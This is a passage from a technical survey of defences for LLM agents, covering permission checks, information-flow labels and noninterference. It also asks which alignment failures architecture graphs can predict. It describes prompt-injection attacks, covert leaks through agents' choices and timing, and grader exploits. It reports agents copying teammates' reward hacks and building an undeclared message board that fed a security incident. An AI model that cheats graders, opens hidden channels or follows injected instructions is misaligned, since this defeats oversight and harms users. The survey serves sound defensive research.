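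Progent's rules check what a value is, but not where it came from. AuthGraph, which Wang, Li and Tian introduced in May 2026, adds a check on the source by comparing two graphs. A provenance graph records what the agent did and which information it appeared to use. An authorisation graph lists the tools the task should need and the proper source of each sensitive argument. A planner model writes the authorisation graph from the user's request and the list of tools, before it sees any outside text.

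In AuthGraph's example, an attacker plants a flight code in a hotel listing. The agent calls `book_flight`, which the task requires, but the authorisation graph only allows flight codes from `search_flights`. The checker blocks the booking because the code isn't in that tool's results. AuthGraph reduced the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 40% to 1%, while task completion fell only from 79% to 76%. Without the check on where arguments came from, 18% of attacks succeeded.

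But AuthGraph's separation isn't complete. If a task depends on what the agent finds, the planner reads that outside text to extend the plan, although it can only use tools from a list fixed in advance. The check still passes if an attacker corrupts the flight search itself. AuthGraph also covers only a single agent, so it would need changes to follow a recipient's address from the reader through the notes to the sender.

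*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) combines both kinds of check. It turns the user's request into capabilities with limits on purpose, resource, arguments, budget, expiry time and how far an agent may delegate them. It then checks each call against these limits and looks for paths by which untrusted or secret data could reach a harmful effect. On eight benchmarks, it had the lowest or joint-lowest attack rate in 76 of 79 comparisons, and the agents lost at most three percentage points of usefulness.

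A separate test on 1,167 cases measured each part's contribution. On the AgentDojo cases, the path check and the capability check each reduced attacks from 37.4% to zero. But agents completed only 13.6% of tasks with the path check alone, compared with 64.6% with the capability check and 76.8% with no defence. This is good evidence for describing authority in detail, because many legitimate tasks also contain a path from untrusted data.

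PACE's formal guarantee applies to a stricter version than the one tested in these experiments. The tested version may allow a call that the path check blocked if the capability check approves it. The comparisons with older defences are also hard to interpret. In PACE's tests with GPT-5.6 Luna, the worst group of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL 36% of the time, while other teams report rates close to zero. Different policies might explain some of the difference, since CaMeL without policies doesn't stop attackers from changing the data in a valid plan.

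Fixed benchmark attacks are a weak test. Willison describes a study in which researchers adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. But PACE stopped all 30 attacks in a small adaptive test, 21 of which succeeded without it. Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure good outcomes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that when 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, agents in most settings completed under 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they took other unsafe routes.

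### Order, frequency, purpose and content

A set of permissions doesn't specify the order in which an agent uses them, but that order can determine whether the agent is safe. Meta allows an agent to browse the web and then open internal systems, provided that its ability to communicate is switched off in between. An agent that opens the internal systems first uses the same permissions, but it has already read internal data when it browses, and a malicious page can contain instructions to disclose that data. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic to CaMeL to allow rules about sequences of calls.

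A capability description that lets an agent send one email also lets it send ten thousand, unless the description includes a limit. Unlike a plain inventory, PACE's budgets can express such a limit.

Purpose is harder to record because it changes with every request. Shi and colleagues point out that `send_email` is appropriate when the user wants to send Alice an update, but suspicious when the user only wants a summary of unread messages. A description written before deployment has to allow both uses. For this reason, Progent, AuthGraph and PACE derive permissions from the current request, which an auditor who sees only the deployed system doesn't have.

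Even exact permissions for a request may not determine what an email contains. Li, Wang and colleagues describe two versions of an email skill, a package of code and written instructions for an agent. Both versions have the same interface, permissions and code, which always calls `send_email(body)`. In one version, the model's instructions are to fill in a fixed template, and in the other they are to copy a password from its context. If a reviewer would judge both versions the same way on the available evidence, they can't safely exempt either from checks during the run.

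## What do information-flow labels capture?

An information-flow label stays with a piece of data and restricts where that data may go next, whichever agent or tool holds it. It can therefore limit what an email may contain, which a permission to send email doesn't do. The mark in taint tracking is the simplest such label, with only two values. The general theory is fifty years old and comes from research on operating systems.

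### Denning's lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gives every file, variable and user a security class, which people now usually call a label. In modern notation, A ⊑ B means that information with label A may flow to a place with label B. The join, A ⊔ B, is the label of anything computed from both A and B. The labels must meet these conditions:

- Every label may flow to itself. If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then A ⊑ C. Two different labels can't each flow to the other.
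- There are finitely many labels, and the lowest one may flow anywhere.
- A ⊔ B is the lowest label to which both A and B may flow.

Labels that meet these conditions form a lattice. Denning justifies the last condition by consistency. If a program is allowed to copy two numbers separately to a place with label C, it can multiply them there, so stopping it from writing the product there directly would be pointless.

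The simplest lattice for confidentiality is public ⊑ secret. For integrity, which concerns whether data is trustworthy, it is trusted ⊑ untrusted. Trusted is on the left because ⊑ shows the direction in which data may flow, and trusted data may go where untrusted data is acceptable, but not the reverse.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also uses a finer confidentiality label for agents, which is the set of people who may read the data. The join of two labels is the intersection of their sets. If Ana, Ben and Chen may read one document, and Ben, Chen and Dee may read another, only Ben and Chen may read a summary of both. If two documents have no reader in common, nobody may read a summary of both.

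### Labels in the email system, call by call

Suppose the notes store in the hand-written loop already contains internal prices that only staff may read. Each piece of data has two labels, one for its integrity and one for who may read it. An agent's context gets the join of the labels of everything in it, and a tool call gets the label of the context the model wrote it from.

| Step | Label of the call | Agent's context afterwards |
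|---|---|---|
| The reader receives its task | | trusted, anyone |
| The reader calls `web_search` | trusted, anyone | untrusted, anyone |
| The reader calls `write_notes` | untrusted, anyone | untrusted, anyone |
| The sender receives its task | | trusted, anyone |
| The sender calls `read_notes` | trusted, anyone | untrusted, staff |
| The sender calls `send_email` | untrusted, staff | |

The third step changes the store's label from (trusted, staff) to (untrusted, staff) because the store now contains both old and new material.

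Costa and colleagues give two typical rules for the last step. An action with serious consequences needs a trusted label, and data may go only to people allowed to read it. An email to a customer breaks both rules, while an email to a colleague breaks only the first.

An analyst can also label the common graph. Each tool and store gets a starting label, and the analyst joins labels along the data edges until no label changes. In the graph of the running example, everything that handles data ends up untrusted. This result is sound but less precise than the table, where the reader's first search is still trusted. The graph has only one `reader` node, so the first and second searches must share a label.

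The confidentiality labels are more useful here. No data edge leads from `notes` or `sender` back to `reader`, so the internal prices can't end up in a search query. In the AutoGen build, the prices can end up in a query because the reader also receives the sender's messages.

Under these rules, the system could never send an email based on its notes. To allow it, the developer has to let the approval step turn an untrusted draft into a trusted one, which researchers call endorsement. Widening the set of readers is called declassification. The lattice doesn't determine who may do either, so an analyst still has to find out whether code or a model acts on the person's answer. A schema could at least mark the steps that lower a label, so that an analyst would know which steps to check.

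### Noninterference

Labels are a mechanism, and the strongest guarantee they could provide is noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, define it for groups of users. One group doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To test this, take any sequence of commands w, delete the first group's commands, and run the rest. Every member of the second group must see the same output as before:

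output(w) = output(w without the first group's commands).

The version for data is that changing secret inputs must not change what an observer sees. If x stands for the public inputs, then for any two secrets s and s′,

view(x, s) = view(x, s′).

For integrity, a web page replaces the secret and the email's recipient replaces the view, so changing the page must not change the recipient.

The two theories differ on transitivity, which matters for human approval. Denning's flow relation is transitive, so if the web page may influence the person and the person may influence the email, the page may influence the email directly. Goguen and Meseguer don't assume transitivity, so their theory can express the policy most developers probably want, in which the page may affect the email only through the person. In Denning's lattice, the developer has to add endorsement to get this effect.

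### Why secrecy compares runs

An analyst can check the rule "never email without approval" one run at a time, because a single log containing an unapproved email proves a breach. No single log can prove a breach of noninterference, because the analyst also needs to know what would have happened with a different secret. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Hyperproperties* (2010), introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement on a whole set of runs rather than on each run separately.

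This difference affects what an analyst can conclude from a graph. Suppose the sender has access to a secret decision about a merger and also sends customers a routine newsletter, always after approval, in the morning or the afternoon. In the first version of the system, it flips a coin to choose the time. In the second, it sends the newsletter in the morning if the merger is going ahead and in the afternoon if not.

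| | Morning newsletter | Afternoon newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Merger going ahead | possible in both versions | possible only with the coin |
| Merger called off | possible only with the coin | possible in both versions |

The first version can do everything the second can, so any rule that holds for every run of the first, such as approval before every email, also holds for the second. But removing some of the first version's possible behaviours broke secrecy, because the second version reveals the merger to anyone who notices when the newsletter arrives.

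Both versions have the same workflow graph, in which a routing step leads to a morning or afternoon branch and each branch passes through approval. The graph is enough to establish the approval rule, but it isn't faithful for secrecy. Over-approximation doesn't help if it means listing every run that might occur, because the list for the second version might include all four combinations in the table and make it look as safe as the coin version.

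A dependence graph can still prove secrecy if it instead over-approximates influence by including every possible dependence. Such a graph would need an edge from the merger decision to the routing step in the second version but not in the first. If no path in it leads from the secret to anything an outsider can observe, the secret is safe.

With ordinary sampling, a language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so almost any output is possible whatever the secret is. A useful definition of information flow therefore has to compare probabilities. Suppose the sender chooses the morning 90% of the time if the merger is going ahead and 10% of the time if not. Either sending time is possible in both cases, but a customer who thought the merger had an even chance can be 90% sure of it after one morning newsletter. None of the extractors discussed so far puts such probabilities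 on edges.

### Flows that carry no data

Denning distinguishes explicit flows, where a program copies or computes data, from implicit flows, where a secret determines whether something happens. The standard example is `if a = 0 then b := 0`. If b was not zero beforehand, anyone who reads b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran.

Denning also describes a program, originally by Fenton, that leaks a secret between two processes even though no process lowers its label. The example also applies to the email system. Suppose the reader now knows about the merger, and the notes store is empty and public.

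1. The reader writes a note only if the merger is off. The note would have a secret label.
2. The sender checks the store and sends the newsletter only if the store is empty.

If the merger is off, the sender finds the reader's note and sends nothing. If the merger is going ahead, the reader writes nothing, the store stays public, and every label check allows the newsletter. Customers who receive it can infer that the merger is going ahead. In that run, no data moved from the reader to the sender, so a trace would contain no write connecting them.

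To catch this, a system has to label decisions as well as data. SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang from the two-day invoice example, does so for plans written in a small language with explicit branches. A planner model writes the whole plan before any tool runs. Let pc be the label of the decisions that led to the current step, and λ(p) the label of a new condition p. SPA checks both branches under the label

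pc′ = pc ⊔ λ(p).

If only public data is allowed in the notes store, SPA rejects the reader's plan because `write_notes` is inside a branch that depends on the merger.

Checking in advance also avoids a leak described by Denning, in which blocking an action during a run itself reveals information. If x is a secret number, a program could deliberately cause x violations, and its owner could then learn x from the log of blocked operations. SPA refuses a plan before any tool has returned a value, so the refusal can't depend on what the tools return.

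In Girrens and Wang's tests, adding the labels reduced successful attacks from four to zero in 949 attempts, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 53% to 29%. Most rejections happened because a plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. The fixed plan had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much protection the labels add. It also used attacks that try to hijack the agent, and didn't test whether the agent's decisions reveal secrets.

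Timing is even harder to capture with labels. Denning excludes covert channels, such as a process's effect on the load of the computer, and Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network packets. If the newsletter's send time is an argument to a scheduling tool, a label can cover it. If the sender acts earlier or later without such an argument, the timing probably falls outside both models. To cover these cases, a common graph would have to record what each decision depends on and what outsiders can observe, including the absence of an email.

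### FIDES

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES, which Cai and colleagues used as the baseline for NeuroTaint, to make labels practical for agents. FIDES starts with the procedure in the table of calls above. With this procedure alone, one untrusted result would mark the sender's context for the rest of the run, as in taint tracking, so FIDES adds two ways to avoid this.

The first is to hide data. If a tool returns data whose label is more restrictive than the context's, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The sender could then call `send_email` with a recipient from the user's request and the variable as the text. The sender's context stays trusted because the model never reads the notes. As in CaMeL, a policy can require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text.

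The second is to reveal a small amount of information about the variable. A separate model without tools can read the variable and answer a narrow question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES includes the answer's type in the answer's label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold an attacker's instructions, so a policy may let it guide the next action.

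Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy covers the data that tools write but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. They argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, since an agent that had read anything secret could no longer use any tool with publicly visible effects. This is a reasonable compromise against most prompt injections, but an agent that makes 128 visible yes-or-no choices could still reveal a 128-bit key one bit at a time.

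They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Label checks, no variables | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average, the agent completed 84% of tasks without checks, 42% with checks alone and 50% with FIDES, so FIDES recovered only about a fifth of the tasks lost to the checks. Travel is an exception because many of its tools may run in an untrusted context, which makes the variables an unnecessary burden. With o1, a stronger model that used the variables better, FIDES completed an average of 16 percentage points more tasks than the agent with checks alone. Current models would probably do better still.

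With checks, the number of successful attacks on the ordinary agent fell from 152 to zero. However, AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it. FIDES's labels therefore identified exactly which fields an attacker could use. A company has to guess which fields those are, and wrongly marking one as trusted could let an attack through.

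One of the successful tasks also shows that an action can be labeled trusted even when the agent ignored most of the evidence. The user asked the agent to change a password if a recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES had hidden the text of the transactions, and the agent didn't look at it. Instead, the agent judged a large payment suspicious from the amounts alone and changed the password. The policy correctly allowed this because no untrusted data had influenced the decision.

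### Measuring flow through the model

The systems above all assume that everything in a model's context may influence everything it writes. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, try to replace this assumption with a measurement. Their method, geometric information flow, estimates how many bits flow from one passage of a prompt to the model's output:

1. Choose a passage, such as a web page in the sender's context. The model represents each of its tokens as a list of numbers.
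2. Add a small random change U to these numbers, with variance τ.
3. Measure how much the next token Y reveals about U. This quantity is the mutual information I(U; Y), which is zero if the change has no effect on the output.

Computing I(U; Y) exactly would take too long for a large model, so they use a formula based on the model's derivatives:

GIF = ½ log det(Id + τM).

Id is the identity matrix. The matrix M describes how sensitive the output is, so that for a small change u, the number uᵀMu measures how far the probabilities of the next token move. Štorek and colleagues prove, with a proof checked by computer, that

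I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ),

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ as the change gets smaller. For small changes, the formula therefore doesn't underestimate the flow by more than a negligible amount.

In the main example for GIF, a hiring agent reads a CV with a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest. In another case, an injected message told an agent to send someone's email to the attacker. The agent wrote to the attacker's address but sent the wrong text, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF attributed 31% of the flow into the recipient's address to the injected message, which would be a useful warning for the email system.

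The researchers also tested whether GIF could separate harmful runs from harmless ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a random harmful run gets a higher score than a random harmless one. GIF averaged 0.80 to 0.91, depending on how many of the most influential tokens they counted. GPT-5.5, asked to find the influential tokens itself, scored 0.73 to 0.87 at about nine times the cost. This test used the benchmark's record of which tokens were malicious or private. In a more realistic setup, GIF selected up to three influential passages, and a language model used them to decide whether to allow the action. The model did about as well with these passages as with the entire run, and sometimes better.

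GIF is a promising way to reduce false alarms, but it doesn't establish noninterference, which has to hold when one secret is replaced with any other. GIF's proof covers only tiny changes to one prompt. A harmless web page might have almost no influence on the agent in one run, but an attacker could rewrite the page so that it takes over the agent in another. GIF's result is also hard to store in a common graph because it applies to one prompt and one model, while the edge from `notes` to `sender` has to represent every run.

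The method also needs access to the model's internals. For closed models, Štorek and colleagues suggest measuring a small open model instead. In their tests on two large open models, using a 0.6-billion-parameter substitute changed detection scores by less than one percentage point. But the proof doesn't carry over from the small model to the large one.

### Predicting label creep from the graph

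Label creep is the tendency of restrictive labels to spread through a system until they block useful work. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates it for different arrangements of agents. The study is probably the best case so far for a common abstraction, because it predicts a practical consequence of labels without reference to any framework.

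In the simulation, agents are nodes and the channels between them are edges. A task is a second graph, in which the nodes are tool calls and an arrow means one call depends on another's output. The main experiments used 1,000 random tasks, each with 20 calls divided randomly among five agents. Some calls introduce a secret label. If two agents must exchange a result but have no direct channel, the result takes the shortest route through other agents, and every agent on the way picks up the result's label.

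Gregory and colleagues define utility loss as the share of tool calls that introduce the secret label or run under it, since a policy might block those calls. They compared ten topologies: a mesh (in which every agent has a channel to every other), a star, a ring, a hierarchy, five random graphs, and an ideal graph with exactly the channels that the task needs. Excess loss is the loss beyond that of the ideal graph. With four sensitive calls out of 20, the results were:

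| Topology | Excess loss |
|---|---|
| Mesh | none |
| Ring | about 3 percentage points |
| Hierarchy | about 4 percentage points |
| Star | about 5 percentage points |

Across the nine topologies other than the ideal one, utility loss tended to be lower where density, the share of possible channels that exist, was higher (rank correlation −0.96). The star does badly because all messages pass through its central agent. One secret message marks that agent, which can then mark the others.

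In the simulation, using more agents reduced utility loss, because each agent's separate context helps to contain the labels. But the number of channels to monitor in a mesh grows from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specific agents also reduced the loss in every topology. A developer could apply both findings to a diagram of the system before choosing between LangGraph and AutoGen.

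The simulation is this general because it leaves a lot out. No language model runs, so the tasks can't change in response to what an agent finds. Agents keep every label they receive, and nothing lowers a label. FIDES changes these last two assumptions by keeping restricted data out of the context and letting policies accept one-bit answers, so its losses could be quite different. The strong correlation is also partly built into the simulation, because extra labels spread when agents relay messages and a denser graph needs fewer relays.

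The simulation also treats every edge as a private channel, but in an AutoGen group chat all participants receive every message, so the first sensitive result marks them all. If four of 20 calls are sensitive and their positions are random, the first comes on average at position 21/5 = 4.2. About 17 of the 20 calls, or 84%, would then introduce the secret label or run under it. An analyst would naturally draw this chat as a mesh, the best of the fixed topologies, because every agent can communicate with every other. A graph of agents and channels can therefore look the same for the best and worst arrangements for label creep, unless its edges also record who receives each message.

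## Which alignment failures leave no trace in the graph?

Nodes, edges, permissions and labels all describe what surrounds a language model, not how the model behaves. One argument against using architecture graphs for alignment starts there:

1. Two systems can share every node, edge and label and differ only in what their models are disposed to do.
2. Some failures depend on that disposition.
3. Therefore, no architecture graph can predict those failures.

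A disposition is a tendency to act a certain way in a certain situation, such as cheating when a task has no honest solution. Suppose the developer of the email system replaces the sender's model with one that exaggerates whenever a sale seems likely. Every check on the graph would give the same result as before, and the person who approves the drafts might not notice the change.

Experiments provide good evidence that some failures depend on the model in this way. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. The agents could read a record showing that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result. After one accepted cheat,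 GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 96% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Two such systems may not have to share a graph, because a schema can name the model. AgentFlow's schema has model nodes, so replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Opus 5.5 would change the graph. But the name is useful only to an analyst who has test results for that model, and results from one test may not apply to another. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

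The word "predict" in the conclusion is also ambiguous. If it means giving the right verdict on every system, the argument holds for any schema that omits the model. If it means doing better than a guess, the graph might still help, depending on how much architecture changes a model's behaviour.

### Changing the architecture and changing the model

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, kept the tasks and scoring the same and varied the agents' roles, connections and memory. The tasks were harmful requests from a malicious user, which the system should refuse. These are the results for GPT-4o on 100 harmful browser tasks and 42 harmless ones:

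| Arrangement | Harmful tasks completed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 93% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, one step at a time | 3% | 93% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38% | 95% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31% | 98% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16% | 95% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7% | 81% |

With the same model, the rate of harm ranged from 3% to 38%. Hagag and colleagues think specialists comply because each gets only a small instruction, such as clicking a button, and so can't recognise the harmful purpose. In the mesh, every agent sees the whole goal. A schema could therefore record whether each agent receives the full task or only part of it.

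However, the safest arrangement depends on the task. When GPT-4o wrote code, the chain was the worst of the three four-specialist arrangements, at 42.5%, and the orchestrator was the best, at 17.5%. The model also matters at least as much as the architecture. With two specialists in the browser, Llama 70B completed 42% of the harmful tasks and Qwen3-VL completed 40%, while GPT-5.4 did not exceed 3% under any division of roles.

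Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, also varied both. They gave single agents and teams 12 business tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics, and scored the ethics of each result from 0 to 1. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
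| Consulting proposals | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Treatment policy for sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |

With the newer model, the team's disadvantage nearly disappeared on two kinds of task and stayed the same on the third. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. For the consulting tasks, Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 organisations with different structures, sizes, roles and connections, and found that these details had little effect. On those tasks, an analyst who knew only that a system had several agents would already have had most of the information the graph could provide.

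One of the failures did leave a trace. Some agents in the consultancy raised ethical concerns by email, and the others ignored these agents and then stopped writing to them. Edges therefore disappear from the observed graph, while the declared graph stays the same because it comes from the contact lists. An analyst could notice the missing edges, but the messages might also stop for a harmless reason, such as an agent having finished its work.

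*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports much smaller average effects. Gringras put safety questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise calls to a model, and scored 60,112 answers. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in safety, the model 1.5% and the scaffold 0.5%. But some individual effects were large and went in opposite directions. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question among several workers and combines their answers. On the same questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so the results may understate how much architecture matters when agents use tools.

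Comparisons of whole frameworks are harder to interpret. *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (2025) tried 13 attacks on five models in two frameworks. The agents refused 52.3% of the attacks in AutoGen and 30.8% in CrewAI. The paper attributes the difference to how the frameworks pass work between agents. But each framework also adds its own instructions to the prompt, so the difference could come from that wording, which no graph contains.

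A graph is more helpful when the model's behaviour depends on a feature that the graph records. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a set of risky scenarios for agents, removing oversight led to unsafe actions in 45 of 86 cases that had been safe before. In one example, agents checked with the user before sharing customers' personal data, but shared it without checking when the user had authorised this in advance and was unavailable. A missing `approval` node is therefore a good reason to test a model without supervision, though it doesn't show that the model will misbehave.

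### The same model in the same graph

The problem goes beyond the model's disposition, because two systems can share both the graph and the model and still differ in safety. Gringras found that the map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the answer options before the question reached the workers. He then added the options to every worker's prompt, which changes no node or edge. On 200 questions, the number of safe answers from Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 157 to 186, close to the 189 it gave without a scaffold. The same change did not improve Llama 4's results.

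Other researchers have changed different things that a typical graph omits:

| What changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents exchanged internal numerical representations instead of text | They complied with more harmful requests |
| Agents received information about the network's restricted visibility | Cooperation collapsed, even without a hostile agent |
| The simulation ran in Japanese instead of English | Giving more agents alignment instructions made the group's behaviour worse instead of better |
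| A simulated business ran low on stock | The odds of a misaligned email rose by a factor of 1.58 |

These results come from *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), *Alignment Backfire* (2026) and *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), respectively. A schema could have attributes for the language and the form of the messages, which a developer usually fixes in advance. But stock levels change during a run, and nobody can list every circumstance that might influence a model.

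### Predicting how cheating spreads

Vaid's experiments on reward hacking are the clearest example of where a graph helps. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

Vaid traced this increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence adds no node or edge, so an analyst cannot tell from a graph of the team that cheating will begin. A schema that stores the full prompt would include the sentence, but the analyst would still have to guess how it would affect this model.

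The graph becomes more informative once someone has cheated. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Here the system didn't label any code as accepted. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. When the honest agents Vaid had planted stayed silent, the overall share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

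An analyst could use the data edges to find which agents would see a cheat. In these networks, one cheater directly exposes six other agents to the cheat, but if all 256 agents read one shared record, it exposes the other 255. Import AI (2026) describes a similar case at Google DeepMind, where 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems and shared a library of results. After about an hour, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

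The edges also help explain why reviewing submissions gave only limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The reviewer controlled the label on a submission, but not whether teammates could read it. A check on the data edges would find this route around the reviewer. Memory also affected cheating. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

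But the graph doesn't show the rate at which cheating passes along an edge. For Claude Opus 5.5, an accepted cheat had no effect. Even for GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate depended on the task, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. An analyst also can't measure a model's cheating rate once and attach it to the model node, because the same model rarely cheated alone but nearly always cheated after seeing an accepted cheat.

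### Which multi-agent failures could a graph show?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), the best-known catalogue of how teams of agents fail. Experts studied 150 records of runs and identified 14 kinds of failure, and the researchers then used a language model to find these failures in 1,642 records from seven frameworks. Problems of system design made up 44.2% of the failures, problems between agents 32.3%, and problems with checking the result 23.5%.

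These categories don't match what a graph can show, but the 14 kinds can be sorted again:

| What a graph could show | Kinds of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| A missing part | No or incomplete checking; no awareness of when to stop | about 21% |
| A route that makes the failure possible | Repeating steps; stopping too early; losing the conversation history; restarting the conversation | about 27% |
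| Nothing specific | Disobeying the task or role; not asking for clarification; drifting off task; withholding information; ignoring another agent; acting against one's own reasoning; checking wrongly | about 52% |

This sorting is a favorable estimate of what the graph can reveal. It assumes that the schema includes execution rules, without which an analyst can't tell whether code limits a loop. The graph also shows only whether a checker is present, so a checker that approves bad work looks the same as a good one. Shen and colleagues observed reviewers that ran the existing tests and approved work without noticing that it conflicted with their own work.

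*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) gives some support for the middle row. It argues that lost histories, restarted conversations and repeated steps require a shared process and don't arise when each agent has its own context. If so, a graph that records which agents share a context could rule these failures out. The claim seems too strong for repeated steps, because a single agent in a loop can also repeat itself.

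*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and suggests that predicting a system's MAST failures from its configuration alone "appears feasible". It bases this partly on three case studies, one of which doesn't fit any MAST failure cleanly. Cemri and Pan provide better evidence that design matters. In one of their case studies, changing only the workflow raised task success by 9.4%.

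Most MAST failures aren't alignment failures in the sense of an agent pursuing something its developer didn't intend. The taxonomy calls its second category "inter-agent misalignment", but the term refers to poor coordination between agents. An agent that repeats a step is usually just incompetent. Withheld information is harder to classify, because an agent that forgets to mention a problem sends the same messages as one that deliberately hides it.

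### Channels that nobody declared

Sometimes the graph omits the channel through which a failure spreads. In 2026, OpenAI ran training and evaluation tasks in which most agents were supposed to work alone. Many of them could download software from a shared package store. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents began to leave notes for one another in the store, which was not intended for communication. These exchanges contributed to a security incident in July that affected Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data.

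According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first built the message board with credentials they had received for ordinary use of the store, so they didn't need to exploit a vulnerability. A graph based on the store's purpose has an edge from the store to each agent, for downloads. A graph based on what the credentials allowed would also have an edge from each agent to the store. With both kinds of edge, any agent can send information to any other through the store, so n agents have n(n − 1) one-way channels, or 9,900 for 100 agents.

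An analyst could also miss the channel by drawing each run separately, since every graph would then contain one agent and one store. To find it, the analyst has to treat all runs that share a writable resource as one system, which means checking every cache, log and server that agents can write to. Closing one route may not be enough, because agents found another way to leave messages in the store after OpenAI rebuilt it.

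Even a complete graph would only have shown that the agents could communicate. Whether they did depended on their training and tasks. OpenAI believes that agents developed the habit of communicating from training in which they had an official collaboration tool. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

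OpenAI also measured how often a model tampered with infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate with the production version of the surrounding software and its system prompt was less than 1% of the rate with a simpler research prompt. OpenAI changed the software and the prompt together, so it is unclear how much of the difference a graph could represent.

### Goal and reasoning nodes

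One response is to add the missing information to the graph, as Agent-BOM does with its goal and reasoning nodes. A goal node can easily store the goal the user assigned, but the agent may pursue a different one. In Vaid's experiments, the agents that cheated and the agents that reported the faulty test had the same assignment. Hammond and colleagues also warned that groups of agents might develop goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual" (quoted in Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*).

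Reasoning nodes contain more direct evidence because they record what a model writes before it acts, which is sometimes very revealing. OpenAI found that its models wrote very explicitly about trying to deceive the automatic graders, and it used their reasoning to work out how the unauthorised communication had begun. Vaid's agents often mentioned the accepted cheat as their reason for copying it.

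But Vaid doesn't rely on these explanations, because earlier studies found that written reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour. The stronger evidence is that agents copied the same cheat more often when Vaid changed only its label to "accepted". Vaid also used a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, to measure how far a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, treated cheating as permitted. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating is allowed), agents that saw the accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw it without a label scored 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap, so this only weakly supports the agents' explanation.

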